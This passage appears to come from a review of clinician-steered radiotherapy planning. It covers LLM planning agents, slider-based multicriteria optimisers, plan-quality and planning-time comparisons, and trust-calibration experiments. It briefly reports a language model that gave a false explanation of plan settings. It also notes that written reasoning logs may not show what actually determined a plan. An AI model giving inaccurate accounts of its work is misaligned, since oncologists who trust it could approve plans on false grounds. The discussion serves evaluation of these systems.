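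A planning system that accepts written or spoken requests must convert them into numbers. In Jafar and colleagues' system, for example, one program transcribes a physician's spoken request and GPT-4o sorts it into fixed categories. "The target coverage is poor" becomes "target coverage: bad, organ dose: unchanged". The software converts this into a requirement to raise a near-minimum target dose by at least 5%. It then searches for settings that achieve the rise and returns to the first plan if it finds none.

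The physician said "poor", and the developers decided this meant 5%. They also limited the search to two settings, the coverage priority and the number of smaller fields added to each beam. Neither setting is specific to one part of the brain, so a request to reduce hot spots in the parietal region may change the dose elsewhere too. If the search fails, the software should report the failure, or the physician could mistake the original plan for the best response to her request.

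A language-model agent has more freedom because it can run other software, look at the result and decide what to try next. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to Eclipse and gave the model the goals physicians had written for 20 head and neck patients. In each round, the agent reads the doses and penalties, compares them with the goals, writes out its reasons and enters new constraints. The physician gives no instructions once the search starts.

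Some of those goals were vague. For one patient, the physician wrote only "minimize" for the pharynx, and the agent started with a median dose of 45 Gy, which it described as "well below the current dose, but not so low as to risk infeasibility". Physicians also sometimes omitted a number for a parotid that overlapped the target, which led human planners to concentrate on other organs, but the agent kept trying to spare the parotid. Only the physician could say whether this was a better plan or a misreading of what they wanted.

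On average, the agent's plans lowered the median pharynx dose from 47.5 Gy in the original plans to 39.9 Gy, but raised the maximum brainstem dose from 22.1 to 24.6 Gy. The agent's plans also depended on background instructions from the researchers about suitable constraint values and their likely effects. Without these, the pharynx dose was 49.2 Gy. Removing the instructions changed the pharynx dose more than replacing the human planner with the agent did, yet a physician who wrote only the clinical goals would never see the instructions.

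### One refinement in radiosurgery

*Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a plan goes back to the agent. Radiosurgery delivers a high dose to a small target in one session, so conformity (how closely the high-dose region fits the target) is especially important. The agent, SAGE, builds on the same group's earlier prostate cancer agent, DOLA. It planned treatment for 41 patients with brain metastases, adjusting the optimiser up to ten times per plan. The researchers ran it once with a standard language model and once with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

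A medical physicist reviewed every plan and returned those that missed the conformity benchmark, each with the same written request to improve conformity while keeping the target coverage and the organ limits. Conformity improved with both the reasoning model (p < 0.001) and the standard model (p = 0.007), and the reasoning model's median conformity came close to that of the original human plans.

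The agent can therefore act on a written request. However, the researchers don't say how many plans were sent back, and they had no comparison group in which the agent tried again without the request, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt. The physicist's judgement was real but the feedback was scripted, so the experiment can't show how SAGE would handle an oncologist who objects to one side of one tumour and then changes her mind.

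SAGE also keeps a log of its written reasoning, which Nusrat and colleagues recommend as a record for later checks. The reasoning model's logs contained 457 instances of checking a constraint in advance, compared with none for the standard model, and 609 of weighing a trade-off, compared with seven. A script found most of these by searching for phrases such as "would exceed" and "at the cost of". The counts show that the reasoning model writes about trade-offs far more often, which gives a reviewer something to read, but they don't show that the written reasons determined the plan.

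### Requests and confirmation in proton planning

*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026) describes a system that gives the clinician more to inspect. An automatic planner first makes several plans for the patient. The clinician picks one to refine, and the software keeps the others, with their settings and doses, as evidence. A chatbot agent then talks to the clinician, an evaluation agent looks up doses and checks limits, and a planning agent proposes changes.

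One request was to spare the left optic nerve and three other organs while maintaining the target coverage. The planning agent found an earlier plan that spared the nerve well but covered the target poorly. The nerve's limit was 54 Gy in the current plan and 26.46 Gy in the earlier one, so the agent moved a fifth of the way between them:

0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 26.46 = 48.49 Gy.

It also raised the nerve's weight from 1 to 1.5, then asked for confirmation. After the optimiser ran, the near-maximum dose to the nerve fell from 54.6 to 49.1 Gy.

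The clinician can inspect the proposed settings and the earlier plan they are based on, and nothing changes until she agrees. But she has to approve the settings before she can see the resulting dose, which is available only once the optimiser has finished. The agent also has a tool for changing the dose prescribed to a target. Wang and colleagues expect both physicians and dosimetrists to use the system, so a hospital would have to make sure that only the oncologist can confirm a change to the prescribed dose.

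The researchers tested the planning agent on eight plans. In the table, "coverage" is the share of the highest-dose target that receives the full prescription, and "hottest point" is the maximum dose in that target as a percentage of the prescription.

| Request, shortened | Main improvement | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the right parotid | Mean dose 28.8 → 21.1 Gy | Coverage rose slightly |
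| Spare the oropharynx and thyroid | Oropharynx mean dose 45.0 → 42.8 Gy | Coverage rose slightly |
| Spare four organs, keep coverage | Left optic nerve 54.6 → 49.1 Gy | Coverage 94.2% → 93.6% |
| Spare the brainstem, left lens and left parotid | Brainstem 59.2 → 56.2 Gy | No improvement for the lens or parotid |
| Improve coverage, spare one lens | Left lens 10.5 → 10.0 Gy | Coverage 89.6% → 89.3% |
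| Restore coverage, remove hot spots | Hottest point 129% → 114% | Coverage 79.9% → 80.0% |
| Improve coverage, reduce hot spots | Coverage 91.6% → 92.9% | Hottest point 113.3% → 113.7% |
| Spare the left parotid, improve coverage | Parotid mean dose 30.7 → 21.8 Gy | Coverage 93.0% → 92.9% |

In four of the eight cases, at least one requested improvement didn't happen, and in a fifth case the coverage barely changed. Some requests conflicted, so not every failure was an error by the agent, but the clinician still has to check the new plan against each part of her request. The plans are also not ready for patients, because the optimiser doesn't yet allow for the small positioning and range errors that proton plans need to withstand.

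The researchers wrote all eight requests and the 42 used in training. For each training request, they also edited a model answer, and a second language model rewarded the planning agent for proposing similar changes. How much the agent changes a plan when someone asks for "less dose" therefore reflects the researchers' judgment.

### Checking the explanation

A written explanation helps only if it is true. Before the extra training, Wang and colleagues' model produced an explanation that an earlier plan had spared the optic nerve by raising the nerve's weight to 2. The plan had actually used a weight of 1 and a much lower dose limit. A busy oncologist could easily have believed the false explanation.

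*Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping calculations separate from the text. It describes a plan-checking system in which ordinary software compares the doses with the protocol's limits and the language model only reports the results. In end-to-end tests, the model's summaries always agreed with the calculations. An agent could use the same arrangement to show the stored settings and doses beside the explanation that refers to them.

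That would make the facts easier to check. It wouldn't reveal every preference, because each design keeps them in a different place:

| Design | Where the preference is kept | What the clinician can see | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred weights or reference values | A list of numbers | All of it, if the software displays the list | A planner can overwrite the numbers |
| Dose network with sliders | The network, the sliders and the optimiser's weights | The sliders and the predicted dose | The clinician can move the sliders; the developer controls the rest |
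| Dose network tuned to one hospital | The network | Only the resulting dose | The developer, by retraining it |
| Language-model agent | The model, its background instructions, any stored plans and the clinician's request | The request, the proposed settings and any written reasons | The clinician can change the request; the developer controls the model and usually its instructions |

Changing an agent's model can change the treatment even if the oncologist's words stay the same. Wang and colleagues gave the model the final request in their test, to spare the left parotid and improve coverage, both before and after its extra training. Before that training, the model produced a plan with a parotid dose of 30.4 Gy and raised coverage by 0.6 percentage points. Afterward, it cut the parotid dose to 21.8 Gy but lowered coverage by 0.2 points. The researchers considered both plans clinically reasonable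 and suggested they might suit different physicians. A hospital that updates its agent could switch from one trade-off to the other without any oncologist asking for it.

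## Does clinician steering lead to better plans?

Several studies report better or faster plans from systems that clinicians steer, but most can't show that the steering was the cause. To separate the possible explanations, suppose the invented patient's planner, working by trial and error, reaches 98% coverage with 500 cGy to the bladder. A better optimiser would lower the bladder dose to 480 cGy at the same coverage, no matter who ran it. Her oncologist, trying out the sliders, might then decide that 96% coverage and 440 cGy would be better for her. The planning might also take half an hour instead of three hours, which helps the hospital even if the plan is no better.

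Only one of these gains, the oncologist's choice, depends on steering. A fully automatic program could find the better plan and save the time. To measure the value of the oncologist's choice, researchers would have to keep the optimiser the same, change only who picks the trade-off, and ask oncologists, without telling them who made each plan, which one they would use. One study comes close to this design, and its result is not encouraging for steering.

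### Better optimisation

In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had three novices use RayStation's sliders to plan treatment for 20 past patients with head and neck cancer. The novices had never planned this type of treatment and first practised on five cases. The comparison plans were the ones the hospital had delivered, made by planners with at least five years' experience.

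The novices' plans lowered the mean dose to the parotid gland farther from the tumour from 28.1 to 23.0 Gy, and the mean dose to the whole body from 13.9 to 12.9 Gy, while the target doses stayed about the same. Doses to the swallowing muscles barely changed, which Kierkels and colleagues expected because neither group had listed those muscles as objectives.

However, the experienced planners had used a different system, Pinnacle. They also worked in a fixed order, covering the target first and then lowering the parotid dose as far as they could without losing coverage. The novices had a new optimiser, a template based on experience with the Pinnacle plans, and sliders. Any of these differences could explain the lower parotid dose.

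The cervical brachytherapy results have a similar problem. BRIGHT, the optimiser that Dickhoff and colleagues adapted for cervical cancer, produces a set of plans for each patient. They cite their earlier comparison with delivered plans, in which at least one BRIGHT plan met every EMBRACE-II aim in 88.9% of cases, against 47.2% for the delivered plans. BRIGHT met every limit in all cases, and the delivered plans did so in 88.9%.

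Those are large differences, but the comparison favours BRIGHT in two ways. BRIGHT counts as successful if any plan in a large set succeeds, while the hospital had to choose one plan. The comparison was also based on single fractions, whereas the protocol's aims apply to the total dose, so a clinical team can accept a miss in one fraction and make up for it in the next.

In the six-patient test from the first section, one version of BRIGHT produced no acceptable plan for two patients because it split the high-dose region into separate pieces to spare the bladder and rectum. The panel judged only whether any plan was acceptable, not whether it was better than the one the patient had received.

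Chen and colleagues did compare ALMo's plans with delivered ones, for 20 past patients with cervical cancer. They generated three different plans for each patient, and one clinician picked the closest to his or her own preferences and graded it:

| Grade | Meaning | ALMo | Earlier tool (PNaV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Major improvement: coverage up by more than 3 percentage points, or organ doses down by more than 50 cGy | 3 | 0 |
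| 1 | Minor improvement: coverage up by 0.5 to 3 points, or organ doses down by 20 to 50 cGy | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Minor deficiency: a hot spot outside the target, or no improvement | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | Major deficiency: a hot spot in the vaginal mucosa, an organ over its limit, or no pear-shaped dose | 0 | 18 |

To count as an improvement, a plan also had to avoid making the other side of the trade-off noticeably worse. By this standard, ALMo improved on the delivered plan in 13 of 20 cases (65%). A plan that only equaled the delivered one counted as deficient, so some of the seven plans with grade 2 may have been just as good as what the patient received.

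In other respects, the test favored the new plans. Planning time didn't count, whereas the delivered plans were made while the patient waited with the applicator in place. The clinician graded each new plan relative to the delivered one, so presumably knew which was which. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement rate is about 43% to 82%, and it doesn't account for the possibility that another clinician might have graded differently.

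Picking from three plans also raises the success rate. If each plan had a 30% chance of beating the delivered one, at least one of the three would beat it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The real effect is probably smaller, because plans for the same patient tend to succeed or fail together and the clinician chose by preference, not by grade. ALMo is meant to offer a choice, but the 65% doesn't measure the quality of a typical ALMo plan.

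PNaV is a weak baseline. It lets clinicians explore trade-offs but has no hot-spot control, and the grading scheme treats a hot spot in the vaginal mucosa as a major deficiency. Its poor grades are good evidence that a brachytherapy optimiser needs hot-spot control, but not that steering helps, since PNaV is also a steering tool and nobody moved ALMo's sliders in this test.

Chen and colleagues did use the sliders in a second test, on five other patients. They adjusted the aims and limits until they were satisfied with the plans, selected three from different parts of the trade-off surface, and graded the one most similar to the delivered plan. Three of the five graded plans showed minor improvements and two had minor deficiencies. The paper refers to whoever steered only as "we", and the research team included both computer scientists and radiation oncology staff, so it isn't clear whether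 an oncologist made the choices. Grading only the plan closest to the delivered one also removes most of the effect of choice, because it excludes the plans that differed more.

### Better choices

A study by Müller and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital comes closest to isolating the choice. It used 22 previously treated patients, 12 with brain tumours and 10 who had had their prostate removed. Dosimetrists had planned those treatments with RayStation's sliders. Physicians who had treated these patients then used sliders to make their own plans, with the same beam angles and without seeing the earlier plan.

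For the prostate patients, the physicians exposed less of the bladder and rectum to a high dose than the planner had, and accepted lower coverage of the target's outer margin. For the brain tumours, they tended to give the target more dose and let the maximum brainstem dose rise. This supports the argument that a planner's trade-off may not be the one the physician would have made.

Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was theirs. A second physician, who had done none of the planning, also compared the prostate plans.

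| Who compared the plans | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning physician, brain tumours | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Planning physician, prostate | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second physician, prostate | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The physicians who had steered the planning preferred the dosimetrist's plan more often than their own. The difference wasn't statistically significant, only four of their 17 preferences were strong, and they considered all the plans acceptable. Still, if control over the trade-off reliably produced plans that suited the physician better, they should have preferred their own plans more often.

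There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The dosimetrists could tailor the objectives to each patient, while the physicians mostly worked from a library built with a standard template, which may have left out some good plans. The physicians were also new to the task and got faster as they went. On the other hand, their research version of the software showed plans that the machine could deliver, which should have given them a slight advantage.

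A physician may also want something different when looking at two finished plans than when moving a slider. For one brain tumour, the physician said the best plan would be an average of the two and would have liked to go back to the sliders. This is a reason to let physicians compare their plan with an independently made one before they settle on it.

The blinded ratings in Kierkels and colleagues' study support the same conclusion. Two oncologists scored each plan from 1 to 5 on ten questions. The average score for overall quality was 3.8 for the experienced planners and 3.6 for the novices, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). When the oncologists saw the plans side by side, they preferred the experienced planner's in 60% of cases, despite its higher parotid dose. No oncologist had helped choose the novices' plans, so the ratings tested whether novices could guess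 what an oncologist would want, and they came close.

The two oncologists' scores differed by three points in 1% of the ratings, mainly because they disagreed about how much a tight fit around the target matters compared with sparing the parotid.

Active-MoSH has had a much smaller test. Chen and colleagues asked one expert to find plans comparable to the approved plans for three past patients with cervical cancer, with 30 minutes for each attempt. The expert used four kinds of feedback: moving aims and limits, ranking all the plans shown, ranking only the top few, and choosing between pairs. The researchers scored each plan on six metrics, scaled so that higher was better. They divided each metric by the approved plan's value and averaged the results, so a score of 1 means the plan matched the approved plan on average.

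Active-MoSH averaged 1.11, full ranking 0.82, and partial ranking and pairwise choice 0.80 each. For one patient, the approved plan had 95.6% coverage and a bladder dose of 457.8 cGy. With Active-MoSH, the expert found a plan that was better on both measures, with 96.0% coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 cGy. With pairwise choice, the expert struggled to find a plan better than one with 89.0% coverage and a bladder dose of 556.3 cGy.

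That is a big gap, but the task suited Active-MoSH. Matching an approved plan means aiming for known numbers. A clinician who can set aims and limits can enter those numbers directly, while someone choosing between pairs has to wait for the software to work them out. An oncologist planning for a new patient has no approved plan to match.

The pairwise result also fell below the usual 90% coverage limit. A pairwise system could refuse to show such plans, so part of the gap may come from having limits rather than from learning preferences. In the main simulations, the comparison methods used a different rule for choosing which plans to show. If the case study did the same, it compared whole systems, and we can't tell which part made the difference.

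Another weakness of the score is that it gives all six metrics equal weight. A plan that was 20% better on five of them and 40% worse on the sixth would score 1.10, even though an oncologist might reject it immediately. Chen and colleagues report no blinded review of the plans as a whole. Because the study had only one expert, we also can't tell how much the results depend on who is steering.

The magazine-cover study adds a little support from a larger group of 21 participants. By the second round, Active-MoSH with its check for overlooked options had led to better compromises than pairwise choice or full ranking. Its advantage over partial ranking could have been chance (p = 0.07). But the task involved pictures and two objectives, and the participants had no clinical training.

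### Steering once for a whole hospital

Clinicians can also steer the settings of an automatic planner instead of each patient's plan. Wheeler, West and colleagues (2024) tested this for prostate cancer in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*. An operator uses sliders to find the best balance between competing goals for a past patient, and the software stores the corresponding weights and uses them to plan every later patient's treatment. The developers, at a cancer centre in Cardiff, did this for two outside hospitals after discussing with each what it wanted.

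Each hospital supplied 20 further patients for the test. An oncologist and a dosimetrist at the hospital compared the automatic plan with the delivered one without knowing which was which, and judged the automatic plan better in 31 of the 40 cases:

| Result | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic plan better | 18 | 13 |
| No difference | 0 | 6 |
| Delivered plan better | 2 | 1 |
| Mean rectal dose, delivered → automatic | 29.0 → 25.3 Gy | 30.1 → 28.3 Gy |

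The bladder results were mixed, and the high-dose region generally fitted the target a little less tightly. Both hospitals had agreed to that trade-off during set-up.

This design is stronger than Kierkels and colleagues' because both sets of plans came from equivalent versions of RayStation, with the same machine settings. It still can't separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of the chosen balance. The automatic planner keeps lowering organ doses throughout the search, which a busy human planner may not do. Wheeler and colleagues credit both this and the better-chosen balance, and they had no comparison group in which someone set up the same planner by trial and error.

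Hospital A's later change in practice is better evidence for the value of the choice itself. After seeing the results, its staff began to prioritize sparing the rectum over a tight fit in their manual plans, and their patients' rectal doses fell and stayed lower. They could already have made that trade with their existing software, but seeing the alternative seems to have shown them that their usual plans didn't match their own priorities.

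A single session with the sliders has a large effect. In a separate demonstration, the developers saved two different settings for one patient, and the mean rectal dose differed by 7.4 Gy between the two. When they applied both settings to nine other patients, the average difference was 8.7 Gy. The balance chosen for one patient therefore carries over well to others, which is what a hospital wants unless the balance is wrong and the same mistake goes into every plan.

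The chosen balance also depends on who takes part. Both hospitals settled on one fairly close to their existing practice and gave up some further reduction in rectal dose, while the Cardiff centre gives the rectum higher priority. Like a ranked list, the method applies one balance to every patient. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit all patients and recommend comparing the method with sliders adjusted for each patient. That comparison would test steering much more directly.

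### Steering against full automation

*Planning comparison of five automated treatment planning solutions* (Krayenbuehl, Zamburlini and colleagues, 2018) included RayStation's sliders alongside four more automatic systems. Three hospitals planned treatment for the same 16 patients with head and neck cancer. All five systems met the strict requirements for the targets and for organs such as the spinal cord, so the comparison depended on the mean doses to other organs. For each of these organs, any system within 3 Gy of the lowest dose ranked first, any system 3 to 6 Gy above it ranked second, and so on.

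Pinnacle's Auto-Planning had the best average rank, 1.53. RayStation was second at 1.66, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The other three systems had average ranks from 1.83 to 2.23, significantly worse than Auto-Planning's.

The overall averages obscure a trade-off between the mouth and the salivary glands under the jaw. The RayStation plans gave the mouth a lower mean dose than Auto-Planning did (31.3 Gy against 33.8 Gy), but gave the glands a higher one (36.9 Gy against 33.6 Gy). Some patients would be better off with the first plan and others with the second. The study couldn't detect the benefit that steering is meant to bring, because its ranking weights the two organs equally and no oncologist judged the plans. It does show that steering with sliders gave no clear advantage in overall organ dose.

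Physicians have also preferred automatic plans to manual ones. Kierkels and colleagues cite a study by Voet and colleagues in which they did so in 97% of head and neck cases. That software followed a ranked list of goals, without sliders. The novices' slider plans won only 40% of their comparisons. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the manual plans came from different planners, but they don't suggest that a good plan requires sliders.

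For prostate cancer, Wheeler and colleagues compare their results with a study of ranked-list planning at four hospitals. Mean rectal dose fell by a median of 3.4 Gy in the four-hospital study and 2.8 Gy in theirs. The planning systems and the quality of the original plans differed, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Both methods also involved clinician input, since someone has to write the ranked list.

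Preferences on past cases may not carry over to the clinic. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review, describes work by McIntosh and colleagues on a machine-learning system for planning prostate treatment. Under blinded conditions, 89% of its plans were judged acceptable and 72% were preferred to a human plan. When treating physicians were choosing plans for patients awaiting treatment, their selection of the machine's plans fell by 21%. Preference for plans from ALMo or from Wheeler and colleagues' system could fall in the same way, since reviewers have judged those plans only on past patients.

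### BRIGHT in patients' treatment

*Towards artificial intelligence-based automated treatment planning in clinical practice* (Barten, Pieters and colleagues, 2023) describes the first clinical use of BRIGHT, in high-dose-rate brachytherapy for prostate cancer. Between March 2020 and October 2021, 14 patients received a 15 Gy boost. For each patient, BRIGHT produced a curve of plans ranging from high coverage to low organ dose. The team selected the most desirable plans from the curve and moved them into the hospital's ordinary planning system.

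This gave the clinicians real alternatives, but they had to narrow them down without seeing where each plan put the dose. According to *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface* (2026), clinical users between 2020 and 2024 could view dose maps only for the three to five plans they had already selected. They could easily have passed over a plan with slightly worse numbers but a much better dose shape. The developers have since built an interface for browsing the whole set, and a brachytherapy team has tried it on ten past cervical cancer cases.

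*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Naderian, Soleimanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prostate plans met the dose-volume criteria more effectively. Some of the approved plans still needed manual fine-tuning, though the review doesn't give a number. In some patients, the needle positions limited what any plan could achieve, and steering can't fix that once the needles are in.

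BRIGHT's plans should already be close to Pareto-optimal, so clinicians who changed them manually must have been either choosing a different trade-off or improving something outside BRIGHT's objectives. A record of what they changed, and why, would show which of their preferences the optimiser was missing.

### Planning time

The evidence for saved time is stronger, at least for planners, but the size of the saving depends heavily on the comparison.

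| Case | Time with steering | Comparison time | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, novice planners | 43 min | About 205 min | Hands-on time of experienced planners |
| Prostate, physician's time | 10 min | 7 min | Estimate from staff interviews |
| Brain tumour, physician's time | 16 min | 20–25 min | Estimate from staff interviews |
| Head and neck, RayStation sliders | 116 min hands-on | Under 2 to 15 min hands-on | Four more automatic systems in the same study |
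| Cervical brachytherapy, ALMo | 17.6 min | 30–90 min | Other published studies |

The novices' time saving is probably larger than it looks, because their 43 minutes include computing time. They worked for only about 25 minutes, five preparing and 20 moving the sliders. But they also had a ready-made template and a different planning system, so not all of the saving came from the sliders.

In Müller and colleagues' study, letting physicians choose moved some of the work from the dosimetrist to the physician. The dosimetrist no longer had to explore the trade-offs or revise the plan after the physician had seen it. This saved the dosimetrist about 10 minutes on a prostate plan and 45 on a brain tumour plan, and templates saved up to another 10. The physician spent three minutes longer on prostate plans on average. Müller and colleagues call the physician's time equal because they count only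 the second half of the cases, when the average had dropped from 13 to 7 minutes. That may be fair for a physician who uses the sliders every week, but it is based on five plans.

Krayenbuehl and colleagues' 116 minutes is the worst result for steering. The abstract gives 340 minutes, which seems to include computing time. Much of the time may have gone to adjusting the objectives for each patient, which the planner had to do before the library could be built. Times also varied in the slider studies described earlier, from 40 minutes to about five hours per plan, so a hospital can't assume it will match the fastest.

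Chen and colleagues timed ALMo on five past cases and compared the results with published times for manual planning at other hospitals. Those times vary widely, so the estimated saving does too. It is about 12 minutes against a manual time of 30 minutes, and nearly two hours against the average of two and a quarter hours cited in the AAPM's brachytherapy guideline. The timing also leaves out outlining the organs and the physical checks before treatment. Chen and colleagues say the saving still needs to be confirmed during live procedures, where users will have different levels of skill.

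Part of ALMo's speed comes from its search, which covered about 95% of the useful trade-off surface 14 times faster than trying every combination of settings. BRIGHT produces a set of cervical plans in less than three minutes, or less than four if it also has to keep the high-dose region in one piece. At that speed, computing is no longer the main delay. In the prostate study, moving plans between BRIGHT and the hospital's planning system took much of the time, and a better optimiser wouldn't shorten that step.

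Automation can save as much time without any steering. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes a program by Nicolae and colleagues that plans where to implant permanent radioactive seeds in the prostate. In a study of 41 patients, it took an average of 2.4 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for manual planning, and about the same share of plans needed changes afterwards. This kind of program is the obvious choice for a hospital that only wants to shorten its queue, so the case for steering has to rest on plans that suit patients better.

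### From dose to patient outcomes

Most of these studies measure dose or clinicians' opinions, not what happens to patients. Kierkels and colleagues also used published formulas to predict side effects. The novices' plans lowered the average predicted risk of a dry mouth from 27.1% to 18.7%, based on the dose to the farther parotid. The predicted risk of swallowing problems rose slightly, from 35.4% to 36.9%, which could be chance. The patients had already been treated with the other plans, so nobody could check the predictions for the novices' plans against actual outcomes.

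BRIGHT's prostate study involved patients who received the plans, but it mainly measured doses and planning times. Naderian and colleagues reviewed BRIGHT alongside nine other decision-support systems for prostate cancer and concluded that the field needs prospective studies to confirm that patients benefit.

Such a trial would have to be large. If the true risks of dry mouth were 27.1% and 18.7%, researchers would need about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That difference includes any effect of the new optimiser. A trial of steering alone would give both groups the same optimiser and let the oncologist choose the trade-off in only one, so the difference would probably be smaller. If it were half as large, the trial would need roughly four times as many patients.

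## Does interaction make clinicians' trust more accurate, or only higher?

Clinicians who can steer an optimiser may come to trust it more, but that helps patients only if the optimiser is good enough to justify that trust. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual quality. Over-trust, meaning more trust than that quality warrants, makes clinicians more likely to accept a bad plan. Too little trust is also a problem, because an oncologist who rejects good automated plans keeps patients waiting for manual ones.

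Suppose an oncologist rates her trust in two optimisers on a scale from 1 to 7. One finds the best plans available, and the other gives the bladder 20 cGy more than necessary. She rates them 5 and 4. If a new interface raises her ratings to 7 and 6, she trusts both more but is no better at telling them apart. If the ratings change to 6 and 3 instead, her average trust is unchanged but her judgement has improved. A researcher who asked only about the good optimiser would see trust rise in both cases. To measure calibration, researchers need at least two systems, or two sets of plans, whose quality they know.

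In *Accelerating Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy through Explainability*, Heising (2023) surveyed 206 professionals in radiotherapy and radiology. The first analysis suggested that most already had high trust in AI, so a general lack of trust may not be the main problem in radiotherapy. Heising proposes that explanations raise clinicians' trust by making them feel more in control, but leaves excessive trust to later work.

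In Sohn and colleagues' survey, trust in AI correlated about as strongly with the time it saved (r = 0.57) as with how well respondents thought they understood it (r = 0.51). Time saved is poor evidence of quality, since a program can produce a bad plan as quickly as a good one. Sohn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pattern reflected automation bias.

Clinicians also link trust to having the final say. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, they said they should be able to override the software. Of those surveyed, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI is reliable and accurate. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered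 it and sometimes made no difference.

### Radiotherapy professionals try three ways of planning

Liu, Dwyer and colleagues at Monash University in Australia studied trust in brachytherapy planning directly. For *Understanding the Relationship between Interactive Optimisation and Visual Analytics*, they interviewed three medical physicists, three radiation therapists and one radiation oncologist, who tried a prototype during the interviews. They also included the answers of a co-author, another radiation oncologist, who had tested the interview beforehand.

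The prototype planned where to place small radioactive seeds that stay in the prostate permanently. The user could generate a plan with the optimiser, then add or remove seeds, move needles, or lock some seeds in place and re-optimise the rest. The treatment was focal therapy, which concentrates the dose on the parts of the prostate most likely to contain cancer, but the participants were used to treating the whole gland.

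Each participant was asked to make a plan by hand, judge an automatic plan, improve that plan with the tool, and judge a second automatic plan with a better predicted chance of controlling the tumour. One participant declined to make or improve a plan. The table shows which planning method the eight participants trusted most before and after the session.

| Most trusted method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
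| Interactive | 4 | 4 |
| Manual | 0 | 4 |
| Manual and interactive equally | 1 | 0 |
| None of them | 3 | 0 |

Four of the eight participants changed their answer about which planning method they trusted most, and all four ended up choosing manual planning. By the end, all eight trusted fully automatic planning least. Yet seven of the eight said they would prefer to plan focal treatment interactively, so at least three preferred a method they trusted less than manual planning. One person who came to prefer interactive planning mentioned its speed and flexibility.

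It's hard to say whether automatic planning deserved last place. The participants ranked the second automatic plan about as highly as the plans they had made or improved themselves, which suggests they were too harsh on it. But they disliked the first automatic plan, and someone who has just seen a good plan and a bad plan from the same method has reason to be wary of it. Another participant objected more generally, saying, "I don't trust any black-box."

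Opinions of the treatment changed more. At the start, five of the eight participants preferred whole-gland treatment. By the end, three of the five had switched to focal treatment or a combination of the two. Liu and colleagues conclude that using the tool built trust in focal therapy. However, many participants weren't sure what an acceptable focal plan should look like, and the researchers had no patient outcomes to show whether the extra trust was justified. The steering may not have caused the change, because the prototype also displayed a map of where tumour cells were likely to be, and a participant who switched to focal therapy said the map was really useful.

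### Watching a solver, and trying to beat it

The Monash group then ran two experiments in which they controlled the quality of the software. In *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, Liu, Marriott and colleagues used a routing problem in which electricians must reach customers within agreed time windows while keeping the total driving distance as short as possible. They computed the routes beforehand and presented them as the work of different solvers (optimisers). The good solver's routes were the best the researchers had found in up to 30 minutes of computing per problem.

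In the first experiment, 28 people rated the good solver and a poor one whose routes were 30% worse. Half had some knowledge of optimisation or routing, and the researchers counted them as experts. Everyone saw each solver with and without feedback. The feedback was an animation of the routes the solver had found along the way, next to a line chart of the falling total distance.

Feedback raised trust in the poor solver (z = 3.69, p = 0.0002) and made almost no difference to trust in the good one (z = 0.15, p = 0.89). A z value shows how clearly a result stands out from chance, and the paper doesn't give standardised effect sizes. The number of people who trusted the poor solver more than the good one rose from five of the 28 without feedback to 13 with feedback on both.

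The line chart helps to explain this. In pilot tests, people quickly judged a solver by the slope of its line, so the researchers scaled the charts to make the poor solver's line fall about as steeply as the good solver's. A falling line shows only that a solver has improved on its own first attempt, which a poor solver can also do. Feedback also made people feel that they understood both solvers better.

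When both solvers came with feedback, 13 participants trusted the poor one more than the good one. Only six participants rated the poor solver's routes as at least equal to the good solver's, so at least seven of the 13 trusted it more despite rating its routes lower. Expertise did little to prevent misplaced trust, as the number of experts who trusted the poor solver more rose from one of 14 to six.

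Planning software can include similar displays. The Monash brachytherapy prototype showed the optimiser's progress, and SAGE, the radiosurgery agent, logs its written reasoning. The routing experiment didn't test written reasoning, but such a log could also make a search look convincing without showing whether the result is good.

The second experiment tested whether people judge a solver more accurately when they can change its answers. Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. One group could only look at the routes. Another could drag customers to a different place in the schedule or to a different electrician. The third could also press a button that put one electrician's visits into the best possible order. Everyone rated the good solver, the poor solver and a medium one whose routes were 15% worse.

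People who could only look didn't trust the good solver significantly more than the medium one (p = 0.64). Compared with them, people with the button trusted the good solver more (p = 0.040) and the medium solver less (p = 0.048), so their trust was better calibrated. The table combines the results of the two experiments.

| What people could do | Worse solver | People who trusted it more than the good one |
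|---|---|---|
| Look at final routes | 30% worse | 5 of 28 |
| Watch the solver's progress | 30% worse | 13 of 28 |
| Look at final routes | 15% worse | 5 of 10 |
| Change routes and re-optimise | 15% worse | 0 of 10 |
| Look at final routes | 30% worse | 2 of 10 |
| Change routes and re-optimise | 30% worse | 0 of 10 |

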